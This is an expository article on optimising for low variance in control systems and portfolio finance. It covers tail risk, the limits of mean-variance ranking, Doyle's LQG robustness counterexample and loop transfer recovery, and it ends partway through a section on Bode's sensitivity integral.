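# Optimising for low variance: tail risk and robustness in control, finance and automated decisions

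## What optimising for low variance means

Optimising for low variance means choosing the behaviour that keeps a system's results steadiest. Engineers do this when they design a controller to hold a room at one temperature or a sheet of paper at one weight. Investors do it when they spread money over many securities so that the yearly return swings less, and companies do it when they tune software that orders inventory. Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average, so a low value means that ordinary days look much alike. The worst days can still be severe, because a system can run smoothly for years and then lose more in a day than a more variable system loses in a decade.

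### Terms

A thermostat set to 20 °C, an investor's portfolio of shares, and a program that orders goods for a warehouse every night each produce a number that somebody cares about, such as the room temperature, the year's return or the stock on the shelves. The distribution of that number is the set of values it can take, with the probability of each. Its *mean* is the average weighted by those probabilities. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, which has the same unit as the original number. If the room is at 19 °C half the time and at 21 °C the other half, the mean is 20 °C and the standard deviation is 1 °C.

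A *quantile* is the value that a given fraction of outcomes fall below. For example, the yearly return falls below its 5% quantile in 5% of years. The *tail* is the rare, extreme part of the distribution, which here means large losses unless stated otherwise. *Tail risk* is the probability and size of those losses. Banks often express it as value-at-risk (VaR), the loss exceeded with no more than a stated probability, or as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

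A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy may be as short as "heat below 19.5 °C, stop above 20.5 °C", while the warehouse program turns tonight's stock and a sales forecast into an order. The *objective* is the quantity that an optimiser is set to minimise or maximise when it selects a policy. Both systems are part of a *feedback loop*, because each action changes the quantity that the system measures next, and that measurement determines the next action. A portfolio that an investor buys and leaves alone has no feedback loop, but a large fund that sells whenever prices fall has one if its sales push prices down further.

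The optimiser needs a *nominal model*, an assumed description of the world, to choose a policy. The thermostat's model describes how fast the room cools, the portfolio's model describes how the returns of different shares move together, and the warehouse's model describes how many days the supplier takes to deliver. *Model error* is the difference between the nominal model and the world in which the system runs. A *brittle* system performs well within the conditions its designers planned for and fails abruptly outside them.

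### Squared error splits into variance and bias

Engineers seldom write "minimise the variance" into an objective. They pick a target t for some quantity v and minimise the expected value of (v − t)². Write μ for the mean of v. The error v − t is then the sum of a random part, v − μ, and a constant part, μ − t. Squaring the sum and taking the mean gives

E[(v − t)²] = E[(v − μ)²] + 2(μ − t)·E[v − μ] + (μ − t)².

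The middle term is zero, because v lies on average exactly at its own mean. What remains is

E[(v − t)²] = variance of v + (μ − t)².

The distance μ − t is the *bias*, so expected squared error is variance plus squared bias. An optimiser will trade one for the other. If the target is 20 °C, a heating policy that averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C has an expected squared error of 1. A policy that averages 20.5 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C has a lower error, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, even though the room is too warm on average. Where the designer can easily remove the bias, only the variance remains to be reduced.

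Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so an error of 100 counts ten thousand times as much as an error of 1. The expectation then multiplies each squared error by its probability. An error of 100 once in ten thousand days therefore adds as much to the total as an error of 1 every day, though the two are rarely equivalent to the people affected.

### Why variance became the standard target

In finance, the idea began with diversification. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, because it puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return and never favours diversification. He proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, and choose among "efficient" portfolios, where no other portfolio has less variance at the same expected return or more expected return at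 the same variance. Markowitz recalled in *Harry M. Markowitz*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, that variance "came to mind" as a measure of risk.

It seemed plausible to him because of how variance adds up. If Xᵢ is the share of the money in security i, the variance of the portfolio is the sum of XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ over all i and j, where the covariance σᵢⱼ is positive when two returns tend to be above or below their means together. A portfolio of sixty railway stocks is therefore poorly diversified, because railways tend to do badly at the same time. Estrada's *Mean-Semivariance Optimization* (2007) gives an example from 1997 to 2006. The American S&P 500 index had a standard deviation of 17.8% a year and the Japanese Nikkei 225 had one of 24.1%, but a portfolio with 80% in the first and 20% in the second had one of 16.7%, less than either index alone.

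Control engineers reached a similar objective through a joint project on control in paper making, which the Swedish paper company Billerud and IBM ran in the early 1960s. The project produced minimum-variance control, as the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recounts in *Control problems in paper making* (2001). He had described the on-line results in *Computer Control of a Paper Machine* (1967). The method is the simplest case of linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, and he sets out LQG control and its assumptions in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (1975).

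In LQG control, the nominal model is a set of linear equations with random disturbances, usually Gaussian (bell-shaped). The objective is to minimise the expected sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. In the exact solution, a Kalman filter estimates the system's state by correcting the model's forecast with each new measurement, and the controller multiplies that estimate by a set of gains. The gains do not depend on how precise the estimate is, which makes the solution convenient but also means that the controller acts no more cautiously when the estimate is uncertain.

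Minimum-variance control is what remains when there is one output to hold steady and no penalty on effort. Åström's smallest example has the model

y(t+1) = −a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1) + c·e(t),

where y is the deviation from the set point (the target value), u is the control action, e is a random shock, and a, b and c are numbers that describe the process. The best policy is u(t) = ((a − c)/b)·y(t). Substituting it into the model makes every predictable term cancel and leaves y(t) = e(t): the output deviates only by the newest shock, which no controller could have foreseen. No policy can achieve a lower variance under this model.

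Squared error is popular largely because such a formula exists. For nonlinear systems and general objectives, the optimal policy depends on an entire probability distribution over the system's possible states, and Åström wrote in 1975 that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem that way. Markowitz's problem is tractable for a related reason. Its inputs, the variances and covariances, stay the same whatever portfolio the investor chooses. If the investor counts only downside risk, for example with the *semivariance* (the average squared shortfall below a benchmark), the inputs change with the portfolio, because the portfolio determines which periods count as shortfalls. According to Estrada, Markowitz thought as early as 1959 that semivariance tended to give better portfolios, but stayed with variance for its "cost, convenience, and familiarity".

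The saving in computation matters less now that computers are cheaper, but variance is also easier to estimate than semivariance. Rigamonti (2020), in *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice*, tested this on returns drawn from the monthly records of individual stocks. One estimate of the semivariance used only the returns below the mean. The other halved the ordinary variance, which uses all the data but is biased unless the distribution is symmetric. For a stock mildly skewed towards large losses (a skewness of −0.44), the direct estimate had the smaller expected squared error only with about 800 months of data or more, or about 67 years. For one stock very strongly skewed towards large gains, the direct estimate was better at every length tested. The advantage of using variance therefore depends on how skewed the returns are and how long the record is.

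Fluctuation also costs money in itself. A buyer of paper accepts a batch if no more than a given fraction of it falls outside agreed limits, so the manufacturer aims inside them. Åström points out that with smaller fluctuations the manufacturer can aim closer to the limit, keep the same acceptance rate, and save raw material or energy. The Japanese statistician Genichi Taguchi argued that a part just inside its tolerance is worse than a part on target, and that the loss grows with the square of the deviation. On that assumption, average loss is proportional to variance plus squared bias, so reducing variance is worthwhile even when every part passes inspection.

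These reasons still matter, though few people now apply the portfolio rule in its plain form. Palomar (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization*, says the idea is still central to the field but that most practitioners combine it with heuristics or avoid it. Markowitz (1976) wrote in *Markowitz Revisited* that an inadequate analysis "merely gives us the wrong answer at low cost", but how much a wrong answer costs an investor depends on the losses in the tail.

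### How low variance can go with large losses

Lower variance often lowers tail risk too. If a room's temperature has a Gaussian distribution and its pipes freeze at three standard deviations below the mean, about one reading in 740 will be cold enough to freeze them. Halving the standard deviation puts the same temperature six standard deviations below the mean, and the chance drops to about one in a billion. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of being k or more standard deviations from the mean to at most 1/k², whatever the distribution's shape. In the same example, that limit falls from 11% to 3%, a much smaller improvement than in the Gaussian case.

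Rigamonti also found evidence in markets, building portfolios from 28 large American stocks with weekly returns from 1990 to 2016 and comparing them on weeks that the optimiser had not seen. With five years of data for each estimate, the portfolio that minimised variance had a better CVaR than the portfolios that minimised CVaR directly. Five years contain about 260 weeks, so the worst 5% is only 13 observations, which is very little data for optimising CVaR. The result covers ordinary shares and the worst week in twenty. It is weak evidence about losses that come once in thirty years, or about strategies whose payoffs are lopsided by design. The practical task is to find out when lower variance stops lowering tail risk, which can happen in three ways.

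**Variance can misdescribe the tail even when the distribution is known.** A bet that wins or loses 1 with equal probability has exactly the same mean (0) and variance (1) as a bet that loses 100 once in 10,001 times and gains 0.01 otherwise. An optimiser that uses only mean and variance ranks the two equally, and would choose the second if its variance were slightly lower. Rigamonti gives a less extreme example with two simulated return series, each with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Most of the variability comes from a few catastrophic losses in one series and from large gains in the other. Better data would not help, because the mean and variance are already correct but do not measure lopsidedness. In 1952 Markowitz mentioned the third moment, which does measure it, linked it to a taste for gambling, and recommended his rule for investors who avoid gambling.

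**The optimised system relies on a nominal model that is wrong.** The minimum-variance policy above works by a cancellation that uses the modelled values of a, b and c. If a = −1, b = 1 and c = −0.2, the policy is u = −0.8y. If the real process then responds more than 2.5 times as strongly as the model assumes, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the deviations grow from step to step. The loop's stability margin is how far the gain or delay can differ from the model before this happens, and the variance computed under the nominal model does not measure it. Åström says that the lack of a suitable model is frequently the main difficulty in applications, that the character of the disturbances is seldom known, and that big ones occasionally arrive. He also reports that the models predicted performance very accurately where engineers had first done careful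 experiments on the plant, so depending on a model does not mean that the model will fail. Markowitz's investor likewise depends on estimated means and covariances, and *Portfolio Selection* leaves open how to estimate them. Robust optimisation, one family of remedies, chooses the decision with the best worst-case result over a set of possible models.

**The optimisation itself changes the tail.** Here the distribution was acceptable and the model adequate at the start, but the pursuit of steadiness removed something that protected the system. What it removes can be information. Åström describes a controller that must learn b, the strength of the process's response, while controlling the process. If it minimises only the expected squared error of the next step, it acts more weakly the less certain its estimate of b is. When the errors in the estimates of b and another parameter, a, are unrelated,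 the action shrinks by the factor b²/(b² + p), where b is now the current estimate and p is the variance of that estimate. With an estimate of 1, the controller acts at half the strength it would use if b were certain when p is 1, and at a tenth when p is 9. Weak actions reveal little about how the process responds, so the estimate can get worse, which weakens the next action again. Åström calls this the turn-off effect. The control signal can stay at zero for long periods, during which nothing corrects a disturbance. Controllers designed to also take into account the information gained from each action avoided the effect in simulations, but computing them exactly took too much computation for any practical problem of reasonable size.

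Optimising for low variance can also remove slack, as the paper mill's saving shows. Suppose the buyer's lower limit is 80 grams per square metre, weights are Gaussian, and the mill lets 2.5% of its paper fall below the limit. With a standard deviation of 2 grams, the mill must aim for about 83.9. If a better controller cuts the standard deviation to 1 gram, the mill can lower its aim to 82.0 and save nearly 2 grams of material per square metre with no more rejects. Now suppose a valve sticks, a fault that doesn't appear in anyone's data, and the average weight drops by 3 grams. About 85% of the paper would be too light, compared with about a third under the old controller and aim. If the mill had installed the better controller but kept its old aim, 18% of the paper would have been too light.

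## Deciding whether variance measures the risk that matters

Suppose a designer has to choose between two policies that both break even on average, and knows the exact distribution of each. Policy A gains 10 or loses 10 with equal probability. Policy B gains 0.2002 with probability 0.999 and loses 200 with probability 0.001. The variance of A is 100, while the variance of B is about 40 (0.999 × 0.2002² + 0.001 × 200²), nearly all of it from the rare loss. An optimiser that minimises variance therefore picks B, whose worst loss is twenty times as large as A's. Whether this is a mistake depends on the shapes of the two distributions and on what a loss of 200 does to whoever suffers it.

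### When lower variance lowers every large loss

Ranking by variance is safe if all candidates' outcomes have the same symmetric shape and differ only in centre and width. Each outcome is then μ + σZ, where μ is its mean, σ is its standard deviation, and Z has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and the same distribution for every candidate. The loss that a candidate exceeds with probability p is qσ − μ, where q is the value that Z exceeds with probability p. Because q is positive for any p below one half, the candidate with the smallest σ among those with equal means has the smallest loss at every quantile beyond the median.

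Gaussian outcomes fit this description. So do outcomes from the wider class of *elliptical* distributions, in which combinations of returns with equal probability density lie on ellipses. Every portfolio of elliptical returns has the same Z. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, proves that the portfolio with the least variance for a given mean therefore also has the least CVaR at every level. Chamberlain (1983), in *A characterization of the distributions that imply mean-variance utility functions*, worked out exactly when investors can choose by mean and variance alone. Noguer i Alonso concludes from this that elliptical distributions are essentially the largest class in which every risk-averse investor can do so.

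Heavy tails alone do not invalidate the ranking. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) lists the multivariate t-distribution and the symmetric Laplace distribution as elliptical, and both have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Heavier tails do change how much a cut in variance reduces the risk. For the pipes in the earlier example, halving the standard deviation cuts the chance of freezing to about one in a billion under a Gaussian. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it cuts the chance from one in 144 to about one in 1,050. An engineer who wrongly assumed a Gaussian would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about a million.

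A designer can check whether the candidates' outcome distributions have the same shape by subtracting each candidate's mean from its outcomes, dividing by its standard deviation and comparing the results. A's worst outcome becomes −1 and B's becomes −31.6, so their variances are not comparable as measures of tail risk. Shapes tend to differ when payoffs are capped on only one side, as when a lender can earn at most the interest but can lose the whole loan. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace several common mistakes about correlation to the same assumption, that what holds for elliptical risks also holds for others.

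### What variance guarantees for any distribution

Even if nobody knows the shape, the variance puts some limit on the tail. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, is

P(loss ≥ mean loss + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²), for any k > 0.

To prove the bound, let Z now be the standardised loss. Whenever Z is at least k, the quantity ((1 + kZ)/(1 + k²))² is at least 1, so the probability that Z is at least k cannot exceed the mean of this quantity. That mean is 1/(1 + k²), because Z has mean 0 and variance 1.

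At three standard deviations the limit is 10%, while the Gaussian probability is 0.13%. The limit is loose, but nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the distribution. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type* (2022) shows that distributions with just two outcomes reach the limit, and no others do. Policy B has such a distribution. Its loss is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, and 1/(1 + 31.6²) is 0.001, which equals the probability of the loss.

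The inequality limits the probability of a loss of 200 or more to at most 0.25% for A and 0.1% for B. The true probabilities are zero for A and 0.1% for B. Lower variance reduces the upper limit, but the actual probability of a large loss can still be higher.

The inequality also limits value-at-risk (VaR). The loss exceeded with probability p is at most σ√((1 − p)/p) above the mean loss, which at 1% is 9.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a Gaussian. In *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, Barrieu and Scandolo (2013) find that between 1% and 5% the limit is roughly three to four times the Gaussian figure. They connect this with the Basel banking rules of the time, which set a bank's capital by multiplying its own average VaR by a factor of 3 to 4. If the distribution has a single peak, a sharper formula in *Peak Value-at-Risk Estimation of Stochastic Processes using Occupation Measures*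 (2023) lowers the 1% limit to 6.6 standard deviations. These limits are useful when a system can be built to withstand such large losses. If it can withstand a loss ten standard deviations above the mean, it is protected at least 99% of the time whatever the shape of the distribution, though losses in the other 1% of cases can be much larger.

### Squared costs and the rejection of better options

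Variance is also the right measure, whatever the distribution, if the harm grows with the square of the deviation. Economists express this as quadratic utility, u(x) = 2ax − x², where x is the payoff, u is its value to the person who receives it and a is a constant. The expected utility is 2aμ − μ² − σ², so only the mean and variance matter. *Elementary proof that mean-variance implies quadratic utility* shows the converse, that if the available distributions are unrestricted, the mean and variance are enough to determine expected utility only when utility is quadratic.

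This curve peaks at x = a and then falls, which wrongly implies that extra money beyond a does harm. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, point out that every possible payoff, not just the average, has to stay below a.

Penalising variance can make an optimiser reject an option that never does worse than the alternative. Compare a sure payment of 1 with a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.99 and 101 with probability 0.01. The lottery has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.99 × 0.01 × 100² = 99. If the score is the mean minus 0.1 times the variance, the lottery scores 2 − 9.9 = −7.9 and the sure payment scores 1, so the optimiser chooses the sure payment.

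The score is not *monotonic*, meaning that an option can rank lower after being made better in some cases and worse in none. Suppose one outcome x, with probability p, rises by a small amount ε. The mean rises by pε and the variance changes by 2p(x − μ)ε. With a penalty of c per unit of variance, the score changes by pε(1 − 2c(x − μ)), which is negative once x is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) state the same threshold in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* and credit it to earlier work by Maccheroni and others. With a penalty of 0.1 the threshold is 5, and the lottery's prize is 99 above its mean, so raising the prize slightly would lower the lottery's score.

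The Sharpe ratio, which investors constantly use to compare funds, has the same flaw. It is the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation. In *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025) take three equally likely payoffs of −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, which have a ratio of 0.811. Raising the best payoff to 2.4 lowers the ratio to 0.802. A manager could then raise it to 0.816 by giving away 0.9 of the 2.4 whenever the best case occurs.

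The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used examples of this kind in 1969 to argue that mean-variance analysis is logically absurd. Johnstone and Lindley think he went too far, since the contradictions disappear when the payoffs stay in the range where the curve still rises. They also describe a simple precaution, proposed by Levy and Sarnat and others, which is to discard every *dominated* option before ranking the rest by mean and variance. An option is dominated if another offers at least as high a chance of reaching any given payoff and a higher chance for some. In the example, this removes the sure payment.

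Another fix is monotone mean-variance, which ignores the part of any gain above a cap and sets the cap where the score is highest. The lottery then scores 1.025, more than the sure payment. Wang and colleagues object that a prize of 1,001 would score no better than one of 101, and they propose a variant that gives every extra unit of gain some weight.

Neither precaution helps with policies A and B. Neither policy dominates the other, and with a penalty of 0.1 the monotone score is −7.5 for A and −4.0 for B. The precautions only stop an optimiser from penalising large gains, so it can still accept rare large losses.

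### Semivariance, skewness and kurtosis

Semivariance counts only shortfalls, so it doesn't penalise the lottery for its prize. With a benchmark of 1, both options have a semivariance of zero, and the lottery is preferable because its mean is higher. But semivariance still favours B over A, because it also weights each squared shortfall by its probability. Against a benchmark of zero, A has a semivariance of 0.5 × 10² = 50 and B has one of 0.001 × 200² = 40.

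Skewness and kurtosis do differ between the two policies. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by σ³, and it is negative when the long tail is on the side of losses. It is 0 for A and −31.6 for B. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by σ⁴, and it is 3 for a Gaussian. Policy A is a fair coin toss, which has the lowest possible kurtosis, 1, as Patzelt (2014) notes in *Instability and Information*. The kurtosis of B is 998.

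However, kurtosis does not distinguish gains from losses. A policy that usually loses 0.2002 and very occasionally wins 200 also has a kurtosis of 998. Adding more moments is not enough either. Johnstone and Lindley cite a proof that no conditions on the first n moments, for any n, can establish that one option dominates another.

Estimation is a bigger obstacle in practice. With n independent observations, the typical relative error of an estimated variance is about √((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the kurtosis. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 200 observations of a Gaussian quantity and about 100,000 of policy B. A few hundred observations of B will probably contain no loss, in which case the estimated variance is zero. The error in an estimate of kurtosis depends on the eighth power of the deviations, so one extreme observation can determine the estimate.

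Some loss distributions have infinite moments. Under a power law, the probability of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−ξ) for large x, and the n-th moment is finite only if n is smaller than ξ. If ξ is 3.5, the variance and skewness are finite but the kurtosis is infinite. If ξ is 1.5, the variance is infinite too. Software will still compute a kurtosis from any finite sample, but the estimate tends to grow as data accumulate, with a jump at each new record loss. Discarding those losses as outliers stabilises the estimate, but Patzelt warns that the result is highly deceptive if the distribution really is heavy-tailed.

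### The case for keeping variance

Variance is still a reasonable measure of ordinary fluctuation, the kind that makes the paper mill use extra material. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, argue that manufacturers prefer a mean-variance objective because it has one interpretable parameter and matches what engineers already mean by process variability. In their case study on superconductor manufacturing, where the product has to be uniform, a learning algorithm with a variance penalty reduced the variability of the critical current (the most that the material can carry without resistance) by 74%.

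Variance also works as an approximation when utility is not quadratic, because any smooth curve is close to a quadratic one over a short enough stretch. *Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) reports that Levy and Markowitz tested this approximation with various utility functions and real return distributions, and found that an investor who knew only each distribution's mean and variance could typically do very well.

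The stretch has to be shorter for a decision-maker who can afford to lose less. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption. If her wealth is 1,000, she would pay about 0.05 to avoid policy A and about 0.02 to avoid policy B, which agrees with the variance ranking. If her wealth is 205, B's loss would nearly ruin her, and she would pay 0.24 to avoid A and 0.56 to avoid B. Her preference switches at a wealth of about 250, although neither policy's variance changes, so whether B is the riskier policy depends on who holds it.

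The variances of independent risks also add up, so an organisation can assess each risk separately and sum the results. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives mean-variance preferences from three simple properties, one of which is that the values of independent gambles add. By the central limit theorem, the total of many independent outcomes with finite variance is close to Gaussian, even if the individual outcomes are not. An insurer with 100,000 independent copies of B faces a nearly Gaussian total with a standard deviation of about 2,000, compared with about 3,200 for as many copies of A, and is right to prefer B. This argument depends entirely on independence. If a single fault can trigger the rare loss in every copy at once, the insurer could lose 20 million.

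### A short decision procedure

A designer can settle most cases with four questions, preferably before choosing an optimiser.

1. Can losses reach much further from the mean than gains? Answer this from how the system works as well as from data, since the record may not contain the worst loss yet. If they can, variance should not be the only measure. If it is gains that reach further, check whether any of them is more than 1/(2c) above the mean.

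2. How much of the variance comes from a few observations? For B, one outcome in a thousand supplies 99.9% of it. A share anywhere near that means that the estimate is unreliable, and that the standard deviation says little about a typical day. If the system can afford the loss that Cantelli's inequality allows at the required probability, the exact weight of the tail matters less.

3. What does a loss ten or a hundred times the usual size actually cost? If the cost grows roughly with the square all the way to the worst case, minimise expected squared error and stop there. If there is a point where something breaks, such as a pipe bursting or a firm running out of cash, put a separate limit on the probability of reaching it, or on a tail measure such as CVaR.

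4. Who bears the extreme loss? Variance may serve an owner who holds many independent risks, each small relative to the owner's capital. It is a poor guide for one household or one patient who takes the whole loss, and for an operator who keeps the steady gains while customers or taxpayers cover the rare disaster. In that last case the operator's own results can have a low variance and a thin tail because the losses appear in somebody else's accounts, so the designer has to measure the outcomes of everyone affected.

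## Checking how much model error a low-variance controller tolerates

The tests so far assume that the distribution of outcomes is known. In a feedback loop, the designer computes that distribution from a nominal model, so the variance doesn't measure how far the plant (the process under control) can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The designer has to check that stability margin separately.

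When control engineers first applied linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control to realistic problems in the 1970s, they learned that optimal controllers could fail when their models were wrong. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and that a design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. Both controllers were optimal for their models, but the optimisation did not require them to tolerate errors in those models.

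### The regulator, the filter and their margins

LQG control has two parts. The first, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), requires exact measurements of every state of the plant, such as the position and speed of a cart. The model is ẋ = Ax + Bu + noise, where x is the list of states, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the control action. The regulator with the lowest quadratic cost is u = −Fx, where the gains F come from a matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

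When sensors are few or noisy, the second part, the Kalman filter, estimates the state as x̂. It corrects this estimate by a gain K times the error in each predicted measurement. LQG control then applies u = −Fx̂. If the model is right, the average cost is the regulator's cost with perfect measurements plus a cost due to errors in x̂, so the designer can optimise the two parts separately.

If the loop is cut at the plant's input and a sine wave of frequency ω is sent in, the wave passes through the plant, the sensor and the controller, and comes back multiplied by −L(jω). L is a complex number. Its size gives the change in amplitude, and its angle gives the shift in phase. If L equals −1, the wave comes back unchanged and would sustain itself in the closed loop. The *gain margin* is the factor by which L can grow or shrink before this happens, and the *phase margin* is the extra lag, in degrees,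 that would cause it.

With all states measured, the Riccati equation implies that |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so L never comes closer than 1 to the critical point −1. At a frequency where |L| = 1, the points 0, −1 and L form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third side at least that long. The angle at 0, which is the phase margin, is therefore at least 60°. By a similar argument, the loop stays stable if the gain falls to just above half its nominal value or rises by any amount. Safonov and Fan credit the gain result to P. K. Wong's 1975 thesis and the phase result to Safonov and Athans in 1976.

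The guarantee applies only at the plant's input. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses it for an aircraft controller that adds a disturbance estimator to an LQR. The full LQR margins hold at the inputs, but the loop through the yaw-rate sensor has an upper gain limit of 32 decibels, a factor of about 40. The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. A digital controller acts in steps, and its upper gain limit is finite. For example, the minimum-variance loop described earlier becomes unstable when the process responds more than 2.5 times as strongly as modelled.

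### Doyle's counterexample

For a few years it was unclear whether any of this protection remains once a Kalman filter supplies the states. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with a two-page note whose whole abstract is "There are none." His plant has two states and one sensor:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ (not a standard deviation in this example), v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is how strongly the plant responds to control, with m = 1 in the nominal model. The objective is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on keeping x₁ + x₂ close to zero.

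The optimal controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates by d(y − x̂₁) with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Plant and filter together form a system of four equations, which is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)df, so stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, both f and d are 4.24, and the loop becomes unstable if the plant responds 5.6% more strongly than the model. With q = σ = 100, a response 0.7% too strong is enough. A response 8% too weak also destabilises the loop when q = σ = 1, and this lower limit comes from a further stability condition. If the controller could measure both states, the loop with q = 1 would stay stable for any increase in m and for a decrease of up to 53%.

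The filter causes the difference. Its internal model uses m = 1 to predict how each control action will affect the plant. When m is larger, the plant responds more than predicted, and the filter treats the excess as the effect of disturbances. The controller then acts on the wrong estimate, and large gains amplify the error.

The weakness doesn't depend on an extreme choice of weights either. Since f and d are always above 4, df is above 16, and a gain error of 6.25% destabilises the loop for every positive q and σ. The example is also unusual because the same disturbance enters both states at once. In most models, the disturbance enters with the control action, or separate disturbances affect each state. But moving the disturbance to the control input while keeping q = σ = 1 raises the phase margin only from 9.0° to 9.2°. Doyle adds that stable plants can also have arbitrarily small margins,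 though his note doesn't give an example.

LQG is now very widely used, often inside model predictive control, which recomputes an optimal plan at every step. Its margins can be very thin, yet there are few reports of failures. One likely reason is that engineers choose moderate weights, test the margins and discard bad designs before anyone uses them, as with the submarine that surfaced only in a simulation.

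A recent case fits this explanation. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed LQG controllers for one of the loops that align LIGO's mirrors. All had phase margins below 10°, while engineers usually want at least 30°. At the worst frequency, the closed loop amplified signals about 70 times as much as it did at very low frequencies. These instruments have no natural penalty on control effort to restrain the optimiser. MacMillan and McCuller judged the controllers unacceptable because the plant drifts, and then added a limit on the peak amplification, a form of H-infinity control.

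The same fragility means that learning a model takes a lot of data. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example with an unknown input strength. It proves a lower limit on the extra control cost of any learning method near such a plant, once data are plentiful. In the paper's example, that limit grows as s^(−3/2), where s is both the sensor noise and the penalty on effort. If s is 100 times smaller, keeping the extra control cost the same therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data. A better algorithm cannot avoid this, though a better experiment or a different plant design can help.

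### Two repairs and their price

In the same note, Doyle suggested a remedy now called *loop transfer recovery*, which Doyle and Stein worked out in *Robustness with observers* (1979). The designer computes the filter as if strong extra noise entered at the plant's input, alongside the control action. The filter then relies less on its prediction of what the control did and more on the measurements. As the fictitious noise grows, K becomes proportional to B, and the loop at the plant's input approaches the regulator's loop, including its margins.

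How much model error the controller tolerates depends on where the noise enters. Raising the noise intensity σ to 10¹² in Doyle's original structure shrinks the tolerated increase in gain to about 0.00002%, whereas noise of the same intensity at the input alone restores the phase margin to 61°.

The table compares the cost, for q = 1, of filters that each use a different fictitious noise at the input. The cost is the average of (x₁ + x₂)² + u² when Doyle's original noise model, with σ = 1, is exactly right. The lowest possible cost with this sensor is 1.

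| Noise model used for the filter | Tolerated range of m | Phase margin | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° | 1 |
| Input noise, intensity 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 18° | 2.5 |
| Input noise, intensity 10⁴ | 0.60 to 2.46 | 36° | 27 |
| Input noise, intensity 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° | 600 |
| Input noise, intensity 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° | 16 million |

Most of the extra cost comes from sensor noise, which the faster filter passes on to the actuator, so a quieter sensor would reduce it. In this example the first step is probably worth taking, but full recovery is useless in practice. The cost would be 0.05 if both states were measured exactly, so adding a second sensor may be better than any change to the filter.

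Loop transfer recovery also requires a *minimum-phase* plant. This excludes plants that first respond in the wrong direction, such as an aircraft that sinks briefly when the pilot pulls up. And it restores tolerance to errors in gain and phase at the input, but the model may be wrong in other ways. *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026) compares an LQG controller before and after recovery on a vehicle suspension whose load can vary. Before recovery, the controller tolerated a 3.3% increase in the suspended mass and any decrease. After recovery, it tolerated a 523% increase but no decrease.

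*Detuning* is simpler. The designer makes the controller respond less strongly, usually by raising the penalty on effort. In the earlier minimum-variance example, the policy u = −0.8y leaves only the newest shock, with variance 1. Halving the action to u = −0.4y raises the variance to 1.25, but the controller then tolerates a process response 5 times as strong as modelled, up from 2.5 times. The weaker policy also remains stable with two extra steps of delay that the model omits, while the original becomes unstable. This added robustness is often worth the 12% increase in standard deviation.

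Detuning does not always work. In Doyle's example it corresponds to a smaller q, which never raises the tolerated increase above 6.25%. An unstable plant needs a minimum amount of control to stabilise it, which limits how far the controller can be detuned.

### Why suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

Some fragility remains whatever method the designer uses. Feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω by the *sensitivity* S(jω) = 1/(1 + L(jω)). The controller suppresses disturbances where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where |S| is above 1. The peak of |S| also measures fragility, because 1/|S| is the distance from L to the critical point −1.

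Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, found a law for the whole curve. If the loop is stable and L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L).

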